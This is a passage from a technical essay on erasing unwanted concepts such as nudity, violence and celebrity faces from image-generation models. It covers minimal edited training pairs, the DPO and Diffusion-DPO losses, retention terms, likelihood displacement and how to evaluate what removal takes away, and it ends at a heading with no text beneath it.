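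For images, loose pairs are riskier than these results suggest. A loose edit gives a classifier one more labeled example, with any accidental change acting as noise, but a generator trained on loose pairs learns any accidental difference that recurs across pairs along with the intended one. I would get variety by making many different pairs, each as close as possible, and use looser pairs only where no close edit exists.

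### From labels to pictures

If these results apply to removal, we should expect two kinds of failure. Training may leave intact a facet of the target concept that never appears in the pairs, and it may remove a harmless feature that disappears along with the target in every pair. The second prediction carries over easily because preference training rewards whatever distinguishes the two sides of a pair, but the first carries over less directly.

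In Joshi and He's model, the unedited feature is still present when the label flips, so the classifier gets evidence against using it. Erasure pairs can work the same way. If NudeNet doesn't detect sexual poses, the dressed counterpart may keep the pose, in which case the pair doesn't train the model to change it. More often, the missing facet is in neither picture, as when pairs made from photographs contain no evidence about oil paintings.

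The effect of missing a facet depends on what the model could do before training. A new classifier can't use a cue until it has trained on it, whereas a generator can already produce nude images and will keep that ability unless the training affects it. Missing a facet is also worse for a generator. A classifier that misses one sign of sexism may still catch the post by another, but a user who wants nudity needs only one facet that still works.

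On the other hand, entanglement may help. If the model draws naked men and naked women with many of the same internal features, training on women could remove both. The text experiments showed some similar transfer, with word-swap training raising accuracy on changed quantities from 61.0% to 70.8% on the yes-or-no questions. We have to measure for each model how far removal spreads from photographs to paintings, or from women to men.

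Adding ordinary examples, the remedy that worked for classifiers, is also harder to apply here. It worked because those examples were labeled and contained the target concept in all its forms. The pictures in a retention term show only things to keep, so they can't supply the facets of nudity that the pairs miss. They could even protect a facet by accident, if someone includes famous paintings to preserve the model's ability to produce art and several of them are nudes.

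### Why 64 pairs seemed to be enough

Park and colleagues varied the number of pairs used to block nudity from 1 to 1,024. Up to 64, more pairs blocked more nudity for the same amount of change to other pictures. Beyond 64, this trade-off hardly changed, and they recommend 64 as a good balance between performance and efficiency.

This means a developer doesn't need thousands of pairs. But all the nudity pairs came from the same two prompts, "naked" and "dressed", so the experiment shows how many pairs of this kind are useful and can't show whether other kinds would have added something.

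More pairs from the same prompts help average out random differences, but they don't reduce systematic ones, such as the bare skin that every pair removes.

Extra pairs are also an inefficient way to cover rare facets. Suppose that the prompt "naked" produces an oil painting once in 1,000 pictures. The chance of getting at least one painting is

$$1 - 0.999^{64} \approx 6\%$$

with 64 pairs, and about 64% with 1,024. Even then, we'd expect a single painting among more than a thousand photographs. Writing the prompt "an oil painting of a naked man" gets one immediately.

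The test may also have missed an improvement. Park and colleagues ran this comparison only on Ring-A-Bell, an attack that searches for prompts whose text representations are close to those of unsafe prompts. They used 95 such prompts for nudity and counted a picture as a failure if NudeNet found exposed breasts, genitals or an anus. If those prompts mostly produce the same sort of picture as "naked", pairs with paintings or crowds couldn't improve the score much. The measure of change to other pictures wouldn't show changes to swimwear separately either.

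Their treatment of violence is closer to what the text research recommends. They used 256 pairs, the same number as in their main experiment on nudity, but divided them equally among the four facets of violence. The pairs for each facet again came from a single prompt. They give no figures for 256 pairs from one prompt, so we can't tell how much the division helped.

A better experiment would copy Joshi and He's design. It would keep the total at 256 pairs but make them from 1, 4, 16 or 64 different prompts. It would then measure how much nudity remains in kinds of picture that none of the pairs showed, and how much worse the model has become at generating swimwear. If the results don't depend on the number of prompts, the model is generalising well and one prompt is enough.

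Until someone runs that experiment, I'd vary the pairs widely, since this takes little extra work. For nudity, we could combine four kinds of subject (a man, a woman, a couple, a crowd), four media (photograph, oil painting, drawing, 3D render) and four settings. That makes 64 combinations, and four pairs for each gives 256. The four counterparts within a combination should differ in how much skin they cover. Some combinations will fail the checks more often than others, so it's better to keep generating until each has four pairs than to make up the total with pairs from easier combinations. Leaving one medium, say drawings, out of the first training run would also show whether removal spreads to media it wasn't trained on. If the model stops generating nude drawings anyway, the pairs probably don't need to cover every medium. If it still generates them, nudity may also have survived in other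 media that nobody thought to include.

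## Training on the pairs

A developer with 256 varied, carefully checked pairs still needs a training objective to turn them into a change in the model's weights. DUO uses DPO, whose derivation shows which parts of a picture the pairs control.

### From preferences to a loss

Let $x^+$ be the clothed picture in a pair and $x^-$ the naked one. Park and colleagues derive the loss as follows:

1. Assume that every picture has a reward $r(x)$, a number for how good it is, and that the reward gap determines how often a judge would pick the clothed picture:

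$$P(x^+ \succ x^-) = \sigma\bigl(r(x^+) - r(x^-)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

   This is the *Bradley–Terry model*. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

2. Look for the model $p_\theta$ that earns the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model $p_\phi$:

$$\max_{p_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_\phi)$$

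   The KL divergence measures how far the two models' outputs differ as distributions, and $\beta$ sets the price of that difference.

3. This problem has an exact solution:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_\phi(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

The best model multiplies each picture's old probability by a factor that depends on its reward. The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

4. Solve for the reward, which gives $r(x) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_\phi(x)} + \beta\log Z$, and put this into the Bradley–Terry model. The unknown $Z$ is the same for both pictures, so it cancels. The loss for one pair is then

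$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^+)}{p_\phi(x^+)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^-)}{p_\phi(x^-)}\right)$$

Each of the two logarithms measures how much more likely one of the pictures has become since training began. The loss falls as the clothed picture's logarithm rises relative to the naked picture's.

A diffusion model can't easily compute the probability of a finished picture, because many denoising paths lead to it. Wallace and colleagues therefore replaced the probabilities with errors in predicting noise, in a version called Diffusion-DPO. In the notation of Patel and colleagues, the change in error on a noisy picture is

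$$\Delta(x_t) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\phi(x_t, c)\|^2$$

and the loss is

$$L = -\log\sigma\Bigl(-\beta\,\bigl[\Delta(x_t^+) - \Delta(x_t^-)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

A negative $\Delta$ means that the edited model predicts the noise in this picture better than the original did, which is a proxy for the picture having become more likely. (Park and colleagues print a plus sign before the last error term, apparently by mistake.) Both pictures are given the prompt $c$, which asks for the unwanted picture, so training changes what the model draws when someone requests nudity. Park and colleagues also leave the cross-attention layers unchanged so that the effect of training depends as little as possible on the prompt's wording.

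$\beta$ determines how far training goes before it levels off. The gap that training has opened is $m = \Delta(x_t^-) - \Delta(x_t^+)$, and the size of each update is proportional to $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. At the start, $m$ is zero and $\sigma$ is 0.5. With $\beta = 500$, $\sigma$ drops below 0.01 once $m$ reaches 0.01, while with $\beta = 100$ the gap has to reach 0.05. A smaller $\beta$ therefore removes more of the target and changes the model more. Park and colleagues tried values from 100 to 2,000, and lowered the learning rate as they raised $\beta$ so that the steps didn't grow. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the updates stop levelling off, and in that case the pictures got somewhat worse and unrelated ones changed as well.

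### What the pairs leave open

Suppose that the reward has two parts, one for nudity and one for everything else in the picture:

$$r(x) = a(\text{nudity}) + b(\text{everything else})$$

In a perfect pair, everything else is the same on both sides, so $b$ cancels and the loss depends only on $a$. Park and colleagues hoped for this because training on the pair then introduces no errors about forests, but it also gives the model no correct information about them. A model could make forests ten times rarer, with and without naked people, and the loss would not change, because both logarithms would fall by the same amount.

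The KL penalty doesn't rule this out. The derivation guarantees only that the trained model is the best one for some reward, and the pairs allow any $b$ in that reward. Preserving the shared content therefore depends on the reference model, mainly because the weights start as a copy of it. If no update affects how the model generates forests, it will keep generating them as before.

That would work if each weight served a single concept. For one pair, DPO moves the weights in proportion to the difference between two gradients:

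$$\nabla\log p_\theta(x^+) - \nabla\log p_\theta(x^-)$$

The trees have no effect only if both pictures produce the same gradient on every weight that helps to draw trees. How a diffusion network processes each part of a picture depends on the rest, so a naked person and a clothed one can lead to slightly different gradients even when every leaf matches. SDEdit also changes the leaves, which adds to the difference. Any part of the gradients that doesn't cancel changes weights that the model also uses for other pictures.

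*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows this kind of spread in a small experiment with a language model. One DPO step on a single pair raised the probability of answers similar in meaning to the preferred one but hardly affected unrelated answers. With many pairs, the update for one pair also affected related answers in other pairs, and the updates interfered with each other.

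### Two meanings of removal

Shared content can change even if the cancelling is exact and training reaches the best possible model. Suppose 20% of a model's pictures show beaches, and 30% of those contain nudity, compared with 1% of the other pictures. A perfect reward is minus infinity for every nude picture and constant for all others. By the formula for $p^*$, the nude pictures disappear and the probabilities of the rest are divided by $Z = 0.14 + 0.792 = 0.932$. Beaches then make up $0.14/0.932 = 15.0\%$ of the output. If we instead replaced every nude picture with its clothed counterpart, beaches would stay at 20%.

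| Kind of picture | Original model | Nude pictures filtered out | Nude pictures replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach, nudity | 6.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Beach, no nudity | 14.0% | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| Other scene, nudity | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Other scene, no nudity | 79.2% | 85.0% | 80.0% |

Both outcomes remove nudity completely, and the pairs can't distinguish them. The formula gives the replacement outcome only if clothed beaches have a reward about $0.35\beta$ higher than other clothed scenes. That difference is part of $b$, and no pair compares a beach with a forest.

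Each outcome fits one of the two standards for an "unchanged" model. A model trained from scratch on data without nude pictures would produce beaches less often, which matches the effect of filtering. Replacement fits better when the edited model is compared with the original picture by picture, because the same noise should still produce the same beach.

For a prompt such as "a beach", filtering and replacement both produce only beaches, though filtering could still make sunbathing rarer. The difference is largest for prompts that ask for the target. Suppose 98% of the pictures for "a naked woman" show nudity. Filtering keeps the other 2% and makes each of them 50 times more likely. These may be odd pictures, such as statues or extreme close-ups. Replacement produces clothed women in the same variety of scenes as before. Most developers probably want replacement for these prompts, but the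 DPO loss doesn't specifically favor it.

### Retention terms

The freedom in $b$ may help to explain why Park and colleagues needed a retention term as well as the KL penalty. Their term is

$$L_{\text{prior}} = \|\epsilon_\phi(x_T) - \epsilon_\theta(x_T)\|^2$$

Here $x_T$ is pure noise, so the term trains the edited model to take the same first denoising step as the original. They apply it only at full noise because a less noisy input would contain parts of a picture, and holding the model's output fixed there could preserve the nudity they want to remove.

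To test the term, they trained models with and without it. At a similar level of protection against nudity, the models trained with it changed much less on other prompts, and the effect was greatest at small $\beta$. Pictures for everyday COCO captions became unrecognisable without the term but still looked plausible with it. So even on pairs that share their coarse features, DPO alone could ruin a model's pictures for unrelated prompts. The ablation doesn't separate the possible causes, which include imperfect pairs, shared weights and the freedom in $b$.

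Patel and colleagues remove concepts from *distilled* models, which make a picture in 2 to 8 steps. Their method, CePU, changes both the preference loss and the retention term. In an ordinary diffusion model, the error in predicting the noise is proportional to the error in predicting the clean picture, so Diffusion-DPO can use either. Some distilled models combine their input and their prediction in a way that breaks this proportionality. CePU therefore measures whether the model's predictions are consistent from one noise level to the next. Write $f_\theta(x_t)$ for the clean picture that the model predicts from $x_t$, and let $x_s$ be a slightly less noisy version of the same picture, made with the same noise. CePU replaces $\Delta$ with

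$$\Delta^C = \|f_\theta(x_t) - f_\theta(x_s)\|^2 - \|f_\phi(x_t) - f_\phi(x_s)\|^2$$

and otherwise keeps the Diffusion-DPO loss. Training makes the predictions more consistent for clothed pictures and less consistent for naked ones. The justification is that the differences between neighbouring noise levels add up to the total error in the predicted picture. Patel and colleagues leave out the interactions between steps, which would be expensive to compute, and acknowledge that this makes their reward a heuristic.

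Their retention term uses the counterpart $x^+$ together with its own prompt $c^+$:

$$L_{\text{RET}} = \|f_\theta(x_t^+, c^+) - f_\phi(x_s^+, c^+)\|^2$$

The total loss adds this term to the preference loss with a weight $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ preserves more and removes less. The chosen values were 100 for celebrities' faces and 10 for nudity, so the right balance depends on the concept.

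Park and colleagues' retention term covers the first steps of generating every picture, but not the later steps that draw the details. Patel and colleagues' retention term covers later steps too, but only for pictures like the counterparts. If every counterpart shows someone in a winter coat, neither term gives the model an example of swimwear to keep. Park and colleagues expect that including similar concepts in the pairs would reduce this kind of damage, but leave this to future work.

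### Training towards the counterpart

We can avoid the freedom in $b$, at least for the training pictures, by specifying exactly what the model should predict. PAIR, the method in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe–Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-weighted Adaptation*, does this with regression. Take a noisy version of the naked picture. Let $u$ be the noise that the frozen original model predicts when it also receives the naked picture and its caption as guidance, and let $s$ be its prediction when it receives the clothed picture and its caption instead. PAIR trains the edited model, given only the unsafe caption, to predict

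$$s - \eta\,(u - s)$$

With $\eta = 0$, the target is the prediction for the clothed picture. A larger $\eta$ pushes the model past that prediction, further from nudity. The target in ESD, an older method, has the same form but uses the prediction for an empty prompt in place of $s$, so it contains no information about what should replace the nudity. PAIR's second round of training uses only text, so that the removal carries over to ordinary prompts.

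Regression trains the model to replace nudity with clothing, because each naked picture has its own clothed target. But it copies confounds more directly than DPO does. If the clothed pictures are slightly brighter, the target includes that brightness, and with $\eta = 1$ it includes twice the difference. Regression also doesn't protect pictures outside the pairs, because the weights that produce them are as entangled as before.

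PAIR compares the two targets on nudity. With an ordinary set of additional weights, switching from the empty prompt to the clothed counterpart reduced the share of pictures with detected nudity from 12.0% to 4.3%, while similarity to the original pictures fell slightly, from 74.8 to 73.5. PAIR also uses the pairs to choose a better starting point for the additional weights, favouring directions that matter for the unsafe pictures but little for the safe ones. With that starting point, the switch reduced nudity from 6.3% to 2.7%, and similarity stayed at about 75. The counterparts therefore helped more with removing nudity than with preserving the rest of the picture, although preservation was the main argument for using them.

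### When both answers become less likely

DPO rewards only the gap between the log-probabilities of the two pictures in a pair. If the clothed picture's log-probability rises by 2 and the naked picture's falls by 3, the gap grows by 5. The gap also grows by 5 if the clothed picture's falls by 1 and the naked picture's falls by 6. In the second case, the model has become less likely to produce either picture, so something else must have become more likely.

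Researchers first studied this in language models, and several attribute it to pairs that are too similar. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) credit Pal and colleagues' *Smaug* with the observation that preferred answers can lose probability when the two answers in a pair differ by only a few edits.

Suppose two answers differ in one word in the middle. The words before it are the same and follow the same text, so their gradients cancel. At the differing word, training raises the probability of the preferred choice. The later words are also the same in both answers, but they follow different text. Pal and colleagues assume that the model predicts these words more confidently after the preferred word. Under that assumption, Yuan and colleagues show that training lowers the probability of every later word in the preferred answer,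 in a simplified setting where training adjusts the word scores directly.

For example, suppose the model has only two possible words at each position. Where the answers differ, the two words are equally likely, and one training step raises the log-probability of the preferred word by 1 unit. At each later word, the model gives the right word a probability of 0.8 in the preferred answer and 0.6 in the other. The same step lowers the preferred answer's log-probability by 0.08 units per later word. With 13 later words, the total decrease is 1.04 units, which is more than the 1 unit gained, so the preferred answer as a whole becomes less likely.

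Yuan and colleagues also derive a more general condition. Write $g^+$ and $g^-$ for the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. To a first approximation, one DPO step changes those log-probabilities in proportion to

$$\|g^+\|^2 - g^+\!\cdot g^- \quad\text{(preferred)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad g^+\!\cdot g^- - \|g^-\|^2 \quad\text{(dispreferred)}$$

The preferred answer loses probability when $g^+\!\cdot g^-$ exceeds $\|g^+\|^2$. Yuan and colleagues call this dependence of each answer on the other's gradient *gradient entanglement*. If $g^+ = (1, 0)$ and $g^- = (1.5, 1)$, for example, the change is $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$ for the preferred answer and $1.5 - 3.25 = -1.75$ for the dispreferred one. However similar the gradients' directions are, the preferred answer loses probability only if the dispreferred gradient is longer, which they often found in practice. If the preferred gradient is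 much longer, both answers can gain probability. That would be worse for concept removal, since the model would become more likely to produce the target.

They tested the effect of shared words by training GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, to label the sentiment of tweets. The preferred answer became more likely when the two answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative". It became less likely when both continued with "sentiment", and a longer shared ending made the fall larger. By their calculation, however, the general condition predicted that the preferred answer would gain probability even with these shared endings. They suspect that the first-order approximation was too rough.

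In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall in the preferred answer's probability *likelihood displacement* and show that it can happen even when the two answers share no words. They trained models on a single prompt to prefer one single-word answer to another. When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. This seems to conflict with Yuan and colleagues' proof that single-word pairs are safe, but that proof holds the model's internal representations fixed, while Razin and colleagues' analysis lets them change.

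Razin and colleagues then trained models to refuse harmful requests. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals, one of which a reward model had ranked higher. After training, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had fallen from 74.4% to 33.4%. To find the pairs responsible, they add up the model's internal vectors over all the words of each answer, giving $H^+$ and $H^-$, and compute

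$$H^+\!\cdot H^- - \|H^+\|^2$$

This score has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition but uses internal vectors instead of gradients. Pairs with high scores caused the most displacement, and pairs of two refusals tended to score higher than pairs of a refusal and a compliant answer. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the fall in refusals.

The number of edited words, which *Smaug* had linked to displacement, didn't predict it in their tests. The tests used ordinary preference data, where even the closest answers probably differ by more than one word, so they don't settle what happens with truly minimal pairs. They do suggest that how similarly the model represents two answers matters more than how similar their wording is.

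Razin and colleagues conclude that training data should contain clearly distinct preferences. Minimal pairs can meet this condition, because a naked picture and its clothed counterpart, unlike two refusals, differ in the behaviour being trained. The result applies more directly to failed pairs, such as AlignGuard's pairs of two harmless pictures, which are much like two refusals. Filtering out failed pairs is therefore important for stable training as well as for avoiding confounds.

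### Fixes and later findings

The simplest remedy is to penalise any fall in the preferred answer's probability. *Smaug* introduced DPOP, which adds a penalty to the DPO loss when the preferred answer becomes less likely than under the reference model. Other methods add ordinary training on the preferred answer. In Razin and colleagues' tests, this also prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering the pairs raised refusals more. Yuan and colleagues suggest scaling the gradients for the two answers to equal length, or applying the loss only to the words that differ between them. For pictures, the second idea would mean comparing only the edited region, though the person in it would still be entangled with other people.

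Later work confirms the problem and shows that some fixes can be unstable. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that both answers also lose probability on test data, so the effect isn't limited to the training pairs. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a similar result for pairs of similar answers, and reports that the preferred answer's probability rose slowly at first and then declined. In *Differential Information Distribution* (2025), DPOP and another fix became unstable on about 100,000 examples. The paper proposes a replacement that adjusts each step so that, if the step is small enough, the preferred answers gain probability and the others don't. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) tries to solve the problem by replacing the KL divergence in the penalty with alternatives.

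The effect can also be milder than a collapse. *ACPO* (2026) tracked rewards, measured relative to the reference model, during DPO training of models that take both images and text. The reward of the preferred answers rose and then fell to about +2, while the reward of the dispreferred answers fell to −25. The preferred answers ended less likely than at their peak but more likely than at the start.

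### Does this happen in image models?

Training on ordinary preference pairs can make a model worse at denoising even the preferred pictures. In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO and recorded the errors on preferred and rejected pictures separately. The gap between the two errors widened as intended, but both errors rose. *Reg-DPO* (2025) describes the same pattern in video models and adds ordinary training on the preferred videos to counter it.

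Fu and colleagues' remedy follows from the gradient condition. They multiply the dispreferred gradient by a factor no greater than

$$\frac{\|g^+\|^2}{g^+\!\cdot g^-}$$

whenever the two gradients point in similar directions. In the earlier example, the limit is $1/1.5 = 0.67$, at which the preferred side's change is exactly zero instead of −0.5. Computing the full gradients would be too expensive, so they estimate the limit from the model's outputs and leave a safety margin. This improved the pictures on standard tests of quality and prompt-following.

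*DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) uses the pairs most like DUO's. The method adds noise to a real video and has the model redraw it twice, producing two videos with the same motion but different details. Training on these pairs preserved motion better than training on independently generated videos, but it lowered visual quality and weakened the match to the prompt. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the reduced variety of the pairs and to a drift away from realistic videos. They largely recovered the lost quality and prompt match by labelling short segments instead of whole videos. In over 60% of their pairs, each video was better in some segments, so a single label for the whole pair had rewarded some of the worse segments.

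None of these experiments removed a concept, so they don't show that DUO's pairs cause displacement. Two of Park and colleagues' observations are consistent with it, though. First, the model produced unrecognisable pictures when they trained it without a retention term. Second, when an attack used the edited model's weights to search for an input that would bring nudity back, the model produced completely corrupted images instead of clothed people. We'd expect this if training had moved probability away from nudity without moving it to the counterparts. However, Patel and colleagues saw little effect from using closer or looser counterparts, although they trained with a retention term.

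A developer can check for displacement with little extra compute by recording $\Delta(x_t^+)$ and $\Delta(x_t^-)$ separately on held-out pairs. $\Delta(x_t^+)$ should stay at or below zero while $\Delta(x_t^-)$ rises. If both rise, it is better to try Fu and colleagues' safeguard or a stronger retention term before loosening the pairs, because looser pairs would bring back the confounds that the careful editing removed.

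## Testing what was removed and what was lost with it

A developer can use errors on held-out pairs to detect that training is going wrong, but those pairs look much like the training data. To find out what the finished model has lost, we have to generate new pictures and check the target first, then the neighbouring concepts, then everything else.

### Is the target gone?

Researchers usually test removal by generating a picture from each of a set of prompts that ask for the target, then running a detector on the pictures. The test prompts should differ from the ones used to make the training pairs. Patel and colleagues used 64 prompts to make the pairs in their celebrity experiments and 64 others for the test.

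A test of 64 pictures can only rule out fairly high rates. If a detector finds the target in none of them, the true rate could still be as high as 4.6%, because a model with that rate would produce 64 clean pictures in a row about one time in twenty. To lower that limit to 1%, we need about 300 pictures, all clean.

Removal rates from different papers may not be comparable, even if they have the same name. Park and colleagues define the "defense success rate" as the share of pictures without nudity. Patel and colleagues use the same term for the percentage fall in the number of exposed body parts. If the original model shows nudity in 40% of its pictures and the edited model in 4%, with one exposed body part in each nude picture, the success rate is 96% by Park and colleagues' definition and 90% by Patel and colleagues'.

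A nudity detector also can't distinguish a good replacement from a ruined picture. The corrupted images that DUO's model produced under one attack count as successes by Park and colleagues' definition, because they contain no nudity. The test should therefore also check what the model draws instead. For a prompt about a naked woman in a forest, it should count how many pictures show a clothed woman in a forest.

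Some unusual prompts can still bring out a concept that ordinary prompts no longer produce, so the removal rate measured on ordinary prompts is a best case. Further training can also bring back an erased concept. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) tries to slow this relearning.

### Are the neighbours still there?

We prompt the edited model for neighbouring concepts it should still be able to draw and count how often a classifier recognises them. We need the same count for the original model, because it may already have drawn some of them badly.

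Patel and colleagues removed German shepherds from a model and tested how well it could still draw five related breeds, including the Malinois, which looks very similar. A classifier recognised the Malinois in only 35.2% of the original model's pictures, so the 35.0% after removal with their method, CePU, is almost no loss. Across the five breeds, recognition fell from 79.0% to 77.8%. With FADE, which doesn't use preference pairs, it fell to 75.3% across the five breeds and to 22.4% for the Malinois.

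The retention term had trained on pictures of the same five breeds, so this apparently near-perfect isolation only shows how well the model keeps concepts that the developers explicitly protected. The test doesn't measure the effect on unprotected concepts, such as a Dutch shepherd or a wolf. A neighbour test should also include concepts that appear nowhere in the training data.

### Is everything else unchanged?

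Researchers mostly use three automatic scores for the rest of the model's output, and each misses some kinds of damage.

**FID**, short for Fréchet inception distance, compares a large set of generated pictures with a large set of real photographs. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of numbers. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the averages of these lists for the two sets, and $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ describe how the numbers vary together, then

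$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\Bigl(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\Bigr)$$

A lower FID means that the generated set looks more like the photographs, but it doesn't show that the model has changed less, because the formula doesn't include the original model. When Park and colleagues removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 3, FID fell from 21.83 to 21.26 with a mild setting and to 20.49 with a stronger one, though the stronger setting surely didn't leave the model closer to the original. Losing a concept that rarely appears in the test captions also has little effect on FID.

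FID also depends on the test set-up, so scores are only comparable within one paper. The unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 13.52 on 30,000 captions in Park and colleagues' tests and 17.56 on 10,000 captions in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe–Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-weighted Adaptation*, the paper on PAIR.

**The CLIP score** measures how well a picture fits its prompt. CLIP is a model that represents pictures and text as vectors in the same space, and the score is usually 100 times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The score can stay high when a picture changes completely, as long as the new picture still fits the prompt. For example, a picture of a woman in a bikini and one of a woman in a raincoat fit the prompt "a woman on a beach" about equally well. In Patel and colleagues' tests on nudity, SAFREE, a training-free method, changed harmless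 pictures a great deal, but their CLIP score only fell from 30.6 to 30.5.

The CLIP score of 19.88 that Park and colleagues report for DUO with $\beta = 500$ is probably a misprint. The original model scores 30.95, and DUO with $\beta = 250$ scores 30.84. A fall of 11 points would mean that the pictures hardly matched their captions, but $\beta = 500$ is the gentler setting, and its FID is nearly the same as the original's.

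**LPIPS** compares two pictures made from the same prompt and the same starting noise, one by the original model and one by the edited model. A vision network extracts features from both pictures, and LPIPS adds up the differences:

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,y)=\sum_l \frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{i=1}^{N_l}\bigl\|w_l\odot\bigl(h_{l,i}(x)-h_{l,i}(y)\bigr)\bigr\|^2$$

Here $h_{l,i}$ is the features in layer $l$ at position $i$, $N_l$ is the number of positions, and the weights $w_l$ come from human judgements of similarity. The score is zero when the two pictures are identical.

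Of the three scores, LPIPS comes closest to testing whether the edited model still draws the same tractor. But it averages over the whole picture, so a small but important change can barely affect the score. If a face fills 5% of a picture and changes by 0.6 while the rest stays the same, the score is roughly $0.05 \times 0.6 = 0.03$, which would normally count as excellent preservation.

### Women, men and ketchup

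Park and colleagues also used LPIPS to look for damage to concepts near the target. After removing nudity, they generated 128 pictures each of women and men. After removing violence, they did the same for three red foods that resemble blood. The table gives the average change from the original model's pictures. ESD, UCE and SPM are older methods that don't use matched pairs.

| Removed | Prompt | ESD | UCE | SPM | DUO, milder | DUO, stronger |
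|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | woman | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Nudity | man | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Violence | ketchup | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Violence | tomato sauce | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Violence | strawberry jam | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

DUO changed pictures of women more than twice as much as pictures of men. Its training pairs may be partly responsible, since the prompt "naked" could have produced mostly women. But UCE and SPM also changed pictures of women more, so the original model probably associates nudity more strongly with women than with men.

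Some of this change may be intended. If the original model sometimes drew women half undressed when the prompt only asked for "a woman", a successful removal should change those pictures. LPIPS measures both a new blouse and a distorted face as change, so telling them apart requires looking at the pictures or running a second test.

On the red foods, DUO did much better than ESD and UCE but slightly worse than SPM on all three. This fits Park and colleagues' warning that their method may affect concepts that look too much like the target. The scores don't measure whether the ketchup still looks like ketchup, which a classifier could have checked.

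### Removing one face and losing others

The most informative test of neighbours is Patel and colleagues' experiment on faces, because all the preference methods in it trained on the same edited pairs. To remove Angelina Jolie from DreamShaper-V8-LCM, a model that draws a picture in four steps, they generated 64 pictures of her and edited each into a picture of an anonymous woman. The prompts ranged from studio headshots to cyberpunk art. After training, they generated three sets of pictures:

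- 64 from new prompts that name Jolie;
- 64 of each of four other stars (Gal Gadot, Scarlett Johansson, Bradley Cooper and Jake Gyllenhaal);
- 64 from the new Jolie prompts with "a woman" in place of her name.

A celebrity detector counted the recognisable faces in the pictures of Jolie and the other stars. LPIPS measured how much the pictures of anonymous women had changed. Patel and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Brad Pitt and "a man". In the table, "target" is the share of pictures in which the detector recognised the removed celebrity, and "others" is the average share for the four other stars.

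| Method | Jolie: target | Jolie: others | Jolie: LPIPS | Pitt: target | Pitt: others | Pitt: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.94% | 67.97% | 0 | 57.81% | 67.97% | 0 |
| DPO | 0% | 8.59% | 0.100 | 0% | 25.39% | 0.064 |
| DUO | 0% | 26.17% | 0.035 | 0% | 28.13% | 0.026 |
| AlignGuard | 0% | 32.81% | 0.060 | 1.56% | 46.88% | 0.041 |
| CePU | 0% | 55.08% | 0.029 | 0% | 58.59% | 0.029 |

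According to the detector's results, all four methods removed Jolie, but they differed widely in how much they damaged the model's pictures of the other stars. Before the removal, 174 of 256 pictures of those stars were recognisable. Afterwards, 22 were recognisable with DPO, 67 with DUO, 84 with AlignGuard and 141 with CePU. These gaps are too large to be due to chance, and all four methods used the same pairs, so the training method has a large effect on how well a model isolates a concept.

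LPIPS barely reflects this damage. When Jolie was removed, DUO kept fewer than half as many recognisable faces as CePU, but their LPIPS scores were close, at 0.035 and 0.029. When Pitt was removed, DUO again kept fewer than half as many, yet its LPIPS was better, at 0.026 compared with 0.029. Conversely, UCE kept exactly as many other faces as DUO after the removal of Jolie, but its LPIPS was 0.235, nearly seven times as high.

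This is because LPIPS was measured on pictures from prompts for anonymous women and men, which a model can draw almost exactly as before even after losing the ability to draw Gal Gadot. CePU's retention term also trains on pictures of this kind, which partly explains its low LPIPS.

The average over the four stars also doesn't show how the loss was spread among them. AlignGuard's 32.81% could mean that all four became about half as recognisable. It could also mean that removing Jolie made the two other actresses unrecognisable and left the two men as recognisable as before, which would give an average of about 34%. A test should therefore report each neighbour separately.

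### Why the other faces disappeared

The choice of counterpart may have contributed to the damage. Each pair matches Jolie with an anonymous woman, so the two pictures differ in fame as well as identity. A model that learned to avoid famous faces would satisfy all 64 pairs.

We could test this by adding ties between another actress and an anonymous woman, under a prompt that names the actress. These ties would penalise a general shift away from famous faces. If the model could then still generate the other stars, fame was probably a confound.

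The pairs can't be the only cause, though, because methods that don't use them also lost many faces. After removing Jolie, ESD's variants kept between 0.4% and 20.3% of the other faces, and FADE kept 23.1%, even though it includes a term for protecting neighbours. The model's features that make Jolie recognisable probably overlap with those for other faces.

CePU did better, but it differs from the older methods in both its preference loss and its retention term, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each contributed. Testing a version of CePU with DUO's retention term would help separate their effects.

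### How large is CePU's advantage?

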